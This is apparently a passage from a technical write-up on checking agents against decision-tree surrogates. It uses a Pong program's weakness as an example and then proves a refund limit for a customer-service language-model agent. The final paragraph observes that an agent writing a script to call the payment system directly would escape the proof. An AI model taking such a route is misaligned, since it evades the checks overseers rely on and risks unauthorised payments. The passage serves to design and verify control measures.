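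A partial surrogate can also suggest what to test in the network. One of their small Pong programs used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six questions. This does no harm in ordinary play, because the opponent's vertical position almost always matches the ball's. But the program played worse when the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball. Using the ball's position instead fixed this without affecting normal play. Running the network against an opponent that stops in the same way would show whether it has the same weakness.

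For a language-model agent, the best candidates for a tree copy are decisions with few inputs and few possible answers. Suppose a customer-service agent makes 5,000 decisions in a run, and 20 of them are about whether to approve a refund. The inputs might be the amount, the age of the order and whether a manager has agreed. With a slack of 1%, a tree that copies only the refund decisions can disagree with the agent on up to 0.01/20 = 0.05% of them, which is 250 times the rate allowed for a copy of the whole agent.

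Suppose a verifier proves that this tree never approves more than $500 without a manager's agreement. The proof needs no model of the customer or the conversation, because it concerns a single decision. If the language model keeps making the refund decisions, it disagrees with the tree whenever it breaks this rule, so at most 1% of runs contain a violation.

It would be simpler to let the tree make those decisions itself. The rule then holds in every run, provided that every refund goes through the tree and that the amount and the manager's agreement come from reliable records, not from the language model's summary of the conversation. If the agent can write a script that calls the payment system directly, the proof doesn't cover refunds made that way.
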